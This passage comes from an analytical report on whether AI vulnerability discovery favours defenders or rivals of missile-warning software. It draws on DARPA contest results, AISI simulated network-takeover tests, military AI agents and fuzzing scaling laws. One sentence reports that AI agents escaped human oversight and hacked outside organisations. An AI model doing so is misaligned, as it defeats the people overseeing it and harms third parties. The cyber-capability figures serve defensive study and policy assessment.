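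The 86% success rate on planted flaws needs more caution, because many of them were easy. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures, on the same code. It found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. But six of the seven AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 22 in all. Some of these required an input in a complicated format, such as a valid spreadsheet, which random changes almost never produce.

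Reliability separated the teams more than skill did. One team's system crashed early, and its main output was more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw. The winning system failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. A tester that has stopped working reports no flaws, which an owner could mistake for a sign that the software is secure. Planting a few known flaws in each test would show whether the tester is still working.

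The repairs were less reliable than the discoveries. Zhang, Park and colleagues had two general AI repair tools try to fix all 63 flaws, then asked human experts to review the repairs that had passed every automatic check. The experts judged 38% of one tool's repairs and 46% of the other's to be wrong. The error rates for the top two finalists were 16% and 21%. Some of the bad repairs stopped a crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. In warning software, a repair that changes what the program does could make the system miss a launch.

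### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only part of an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One simulation has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps.

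A newer version of the same model finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

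AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks about 2.8 times longer and the second about 5.9 times longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not offer the trend as a forecast. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models nearly always succeed at them, so the tests can no longer measure the upper limit of what those models can do.

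The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI says the results don't show how such models would perform against defended, real-world systems. NC3 has defenders, and a rival would have to get in first. Even so, with models improving at this pace, a red team that found nothing using the best model available in January has learned little about what the best model will find the following January.

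Sceptics answer, according to Epoch AI's review of the evidence, that the danger is overstated because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some reassurance about criminals, who have reason to use what they find, but there would also be no catastrophe yet if a state were saving its methods for a war.

### What the US military uses AI for

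Public accounts mostly describe AI that helps to run and defend networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October it had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The agents practise in an isolated environment before working on the Army's network, where people check their work and retrain them.

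US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have a joint task force on putting commercial AI models on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relies on reporting by Politico. Red teams would presumably also need permission to put such models on classified networks before using them on secret warning software.

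These efforts might eventually relieve DOT&E's shortage of testers, but the Army and Cyber Command accounts don't mention testing missile warning. Lawrence notes that AI agents from leading companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations in 2026. An owner could therefore hardly let one attack a live warning network, and for now agents are better suited to attacking copies of it.

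### What the defender gains

The owner of a warning system can give an AI tool the same full access it gives a red team, including the source code, which the contest systems depended on. A rival would have to steal the code and could not be sure its copy was current.

The owner can also repair what it finds, which disables any method the rival had built on that flaw.

The defender's third advantage is that it can test every change to its software before the change enters service, when the rival has nothing to examine. AI seems to help most with this kind of testing. Of the 22 flaws that the contest's systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 came from challenges in which the systems had to look for flaws in a recent change to a program instead of the whole program. FORGE's continual updates would give its managers many chances to test this way.

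### What the rival gains

DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems, so a rival can download them. More powerful models take longer to spread. Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 24 months, according to The Decoder. A state might get them sooner by building its own or stealing them.

That delay helps the defender only if it can fix flaws before the rival gets the same tool. Suppose the defender gets a new tool six months before the rival does and needs four months to test and install a correction. It can then fix any flaw it finds in the first two months before the rival has the tool. If a correction takes nine months, every flaw the tool finds will still be open when the rival gets it.

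Old systems make long repair delays likely in civilian sectors as well as in weapon programmes like those GAO reviewed. Health care takes an average of 491 days to repair a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, a US health research official told reporters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. AI shortens only part of the repair process. If writing a correction takes one week of a 90-day process, cutting that week to 45 minutes saves about 8% of the total time.

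Faster discovery can make the defender's position worse for a while. Suppose a programme finds and repairs 10 flaws a month. AI then triples the discoveries, but the programme can still test and install only 10 corrections a month. After a year it has a list of 240 known, unrepaired flaws. The list helps the programme repair the most dangerous flaws first, but an intruder who steals it would not have to find the flaws itself.

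The rival doesn't have to cover the whole system or repair anything, so it can ignore any component where its tools find nothing. AI-written repairs are often wrong, but that matters to the rival only because a bad repair may leave its attack method working.

### The exponential cost of new flaws

New discoveries don't increase in proportion to computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent testing nearly 300 open-source programs. They assumed that each machine runs a fixed number of test inputs per minute and calculated the effect of adding machines.

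With 512 machines, the tool could take under a minute to find the same flaws that one machine found in about six hours. But each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines. If going from 1 machine to 2 reveals one more flaw in a day, going from 2 to 4 reveals about one more, and so does going from 4 to 8.

Böhme and Falk explain this by noting that a few flaws are easy to trigger and a great many are rare. Each doubling of the search brings another small group of the rare ones within reach, but finding known flaws again adds nothing to the owner's count. The rule fails if only one flaw remains or if all flaws are equally likely to turn up. It is also optimistic, since it assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly.

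For a defender, the important number is how many flaws a rival can still find after the repairs. Suppose that each doubling of the search reveals one more flaw, and that the defender fixes everything it finds. A rival then searches the repaired system with the same tool, making *m* attempts for each one the defender made. The two searches together are 1 + *m* times as large as the defender's alone, so the rival can expect to find

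log₂(1 + *m*)

flaws that the defender missed.

| Rival's attempts for each of the defender's | New flaws the rival can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 99.9% |

(The last column assumes that the discoveries are random and unrelated.)

If the defender searches only as much as the rival, the rival still has a 63% chance of finding a flaw the defender missed. But searching more than the rival works better than the phrase "exponential cost" suggests. Once the defender is well ahead, ten times as much testing cuts the rival's chance by nearly a factor of ten, even though the defender finds only three or four more flaws. An owner who judges testing by the number of flaws it finds would probably stop too soon.

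The table also shows why the length of a test matters when machines do the searching. If both sides have the same number of machines, a two-week test against three years of searching by the rival gives an *m* of about 78, and the rival can expect to find about six new flaws. If the defender also searches for three years, the rival can expect to find one. Each software update adds code that neither side has searched, so the defender has to rebuild its lead.

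This gives a defender with finite resources a ceiling on the probability that a rival with a stated budget and the same tool finds a new flaw. The owner would have to guess the rival's budget, and the ceiling doesn't apply to a rival with a different tool.

### Whether AI escapes the rule

Practitioners who discussed the result with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better tool can reduce the effort needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. The contest fits that view, since the AI systems found flaws that 8,906 processor-hours of fuzzing had not. But even if a tool makes every flaw easier to find, each new one can still take twice as much effort as the last.

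If both sides had such a tool, each would in effect make ten or a hundred times as many attempts, but *m* and every row of the table would stay the same. If only the rival had a tool ten times as efficient, two sides with equal budgets would move from the third row to the fourth.

AI could change the shape of the curve if it made the remaining flaws about equally easy to find. The defender could then find them all with a large enough search, as in Anderson's example with 1,000 bugs instead of a million. The contest can't show whether this is happening, because every team had the same budget limits and ran its system only once. To find out, someone would have to run one AI system on the same code with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the budget and count the new flaws at each step. A steady count would mean the rule still holds, while a count that rose and then fell to zero would suggest that the flaws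 were running out.

### Why deception of sensors is different

A software tester can try thousands of inputs a second and knows that an input has worked when the program crashes. Someone trying to deceive a satellite has neither advantage. Even in software, automated search needs a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code and runs it. The contest's organisers excluded five of the 53 projects from the scoring because those projects had no harness.

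For missile warning, the harness would be a simulator that turns a launch, the weather and the background into what the sensor would report. AI could propose and run enormous numbers of scenes, but it couldn't supply missing recordings of real launches or show that the simulator treats an unusual scene correctly. If the simulator can't represent half of the deceptions that would work on the real sensor, the defender will find at most half of those deceptions, however many machines it buys. A rival with five independent deceptions would then have at least about a 97% chance that one or more of them goes unfound.

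The contest had a milder version of this problem. Some planted flaws caused a crash only when the program ran more than once, and several systems discarded correct findings because they checked each one with a single run. A simulator that differs slightly from the real sensor could mislead testers in the same way.

Neither side has a clear lead in data. The defender has years of recordings from its own satellites and can run the actual model. The rival knows its own missiles better than anyone and can measure them on the ground, but it can't see how the model responds. Firing a missile to test a deception would also expose the deception to the defender's satellites. More computing power would help whichever side had the more realistic simulator.

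AI may still help test the model itself. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought adaptive attacks could not be automated because each one needs careful tuning. An AI agent that can write code, run an experiment and revise its approach might do some of that tuning. The DARPA and AISI results come from ordinary software and networks, so they don't show how well such an agent would work on a learned model.

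### Measuring who gains

A government could find out by running the sealed-file exercise described earlier, in which one team plays the rival. It would run the exercise once without AI and once with AI on both sides. Each side would record when it found each flaw, and the owner would record when each repair entered service.

The share of the rival's methods that the repairs disable could be misleading on its own. Suppose that, without AI, the rival team develops 50 methods and the repairs disable 20. With AI, it develops 200 and the repairs disable 150. The share disabled rises from 40% to 75%, but the rival is left with 50 working methods instead of 30.

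A rival needs only one working method, so the better measure is how often it has none. The organisers could try all the recorded methods on the current version of the system every week for two years. If the rival team had at least one working method in 95 of the 104 weeks without AI, but in 40 with it, automation would have helped the defender. If the figure stayed at 95 with AI, the defender would have found and repaired many more flaws for almost no gain in security.
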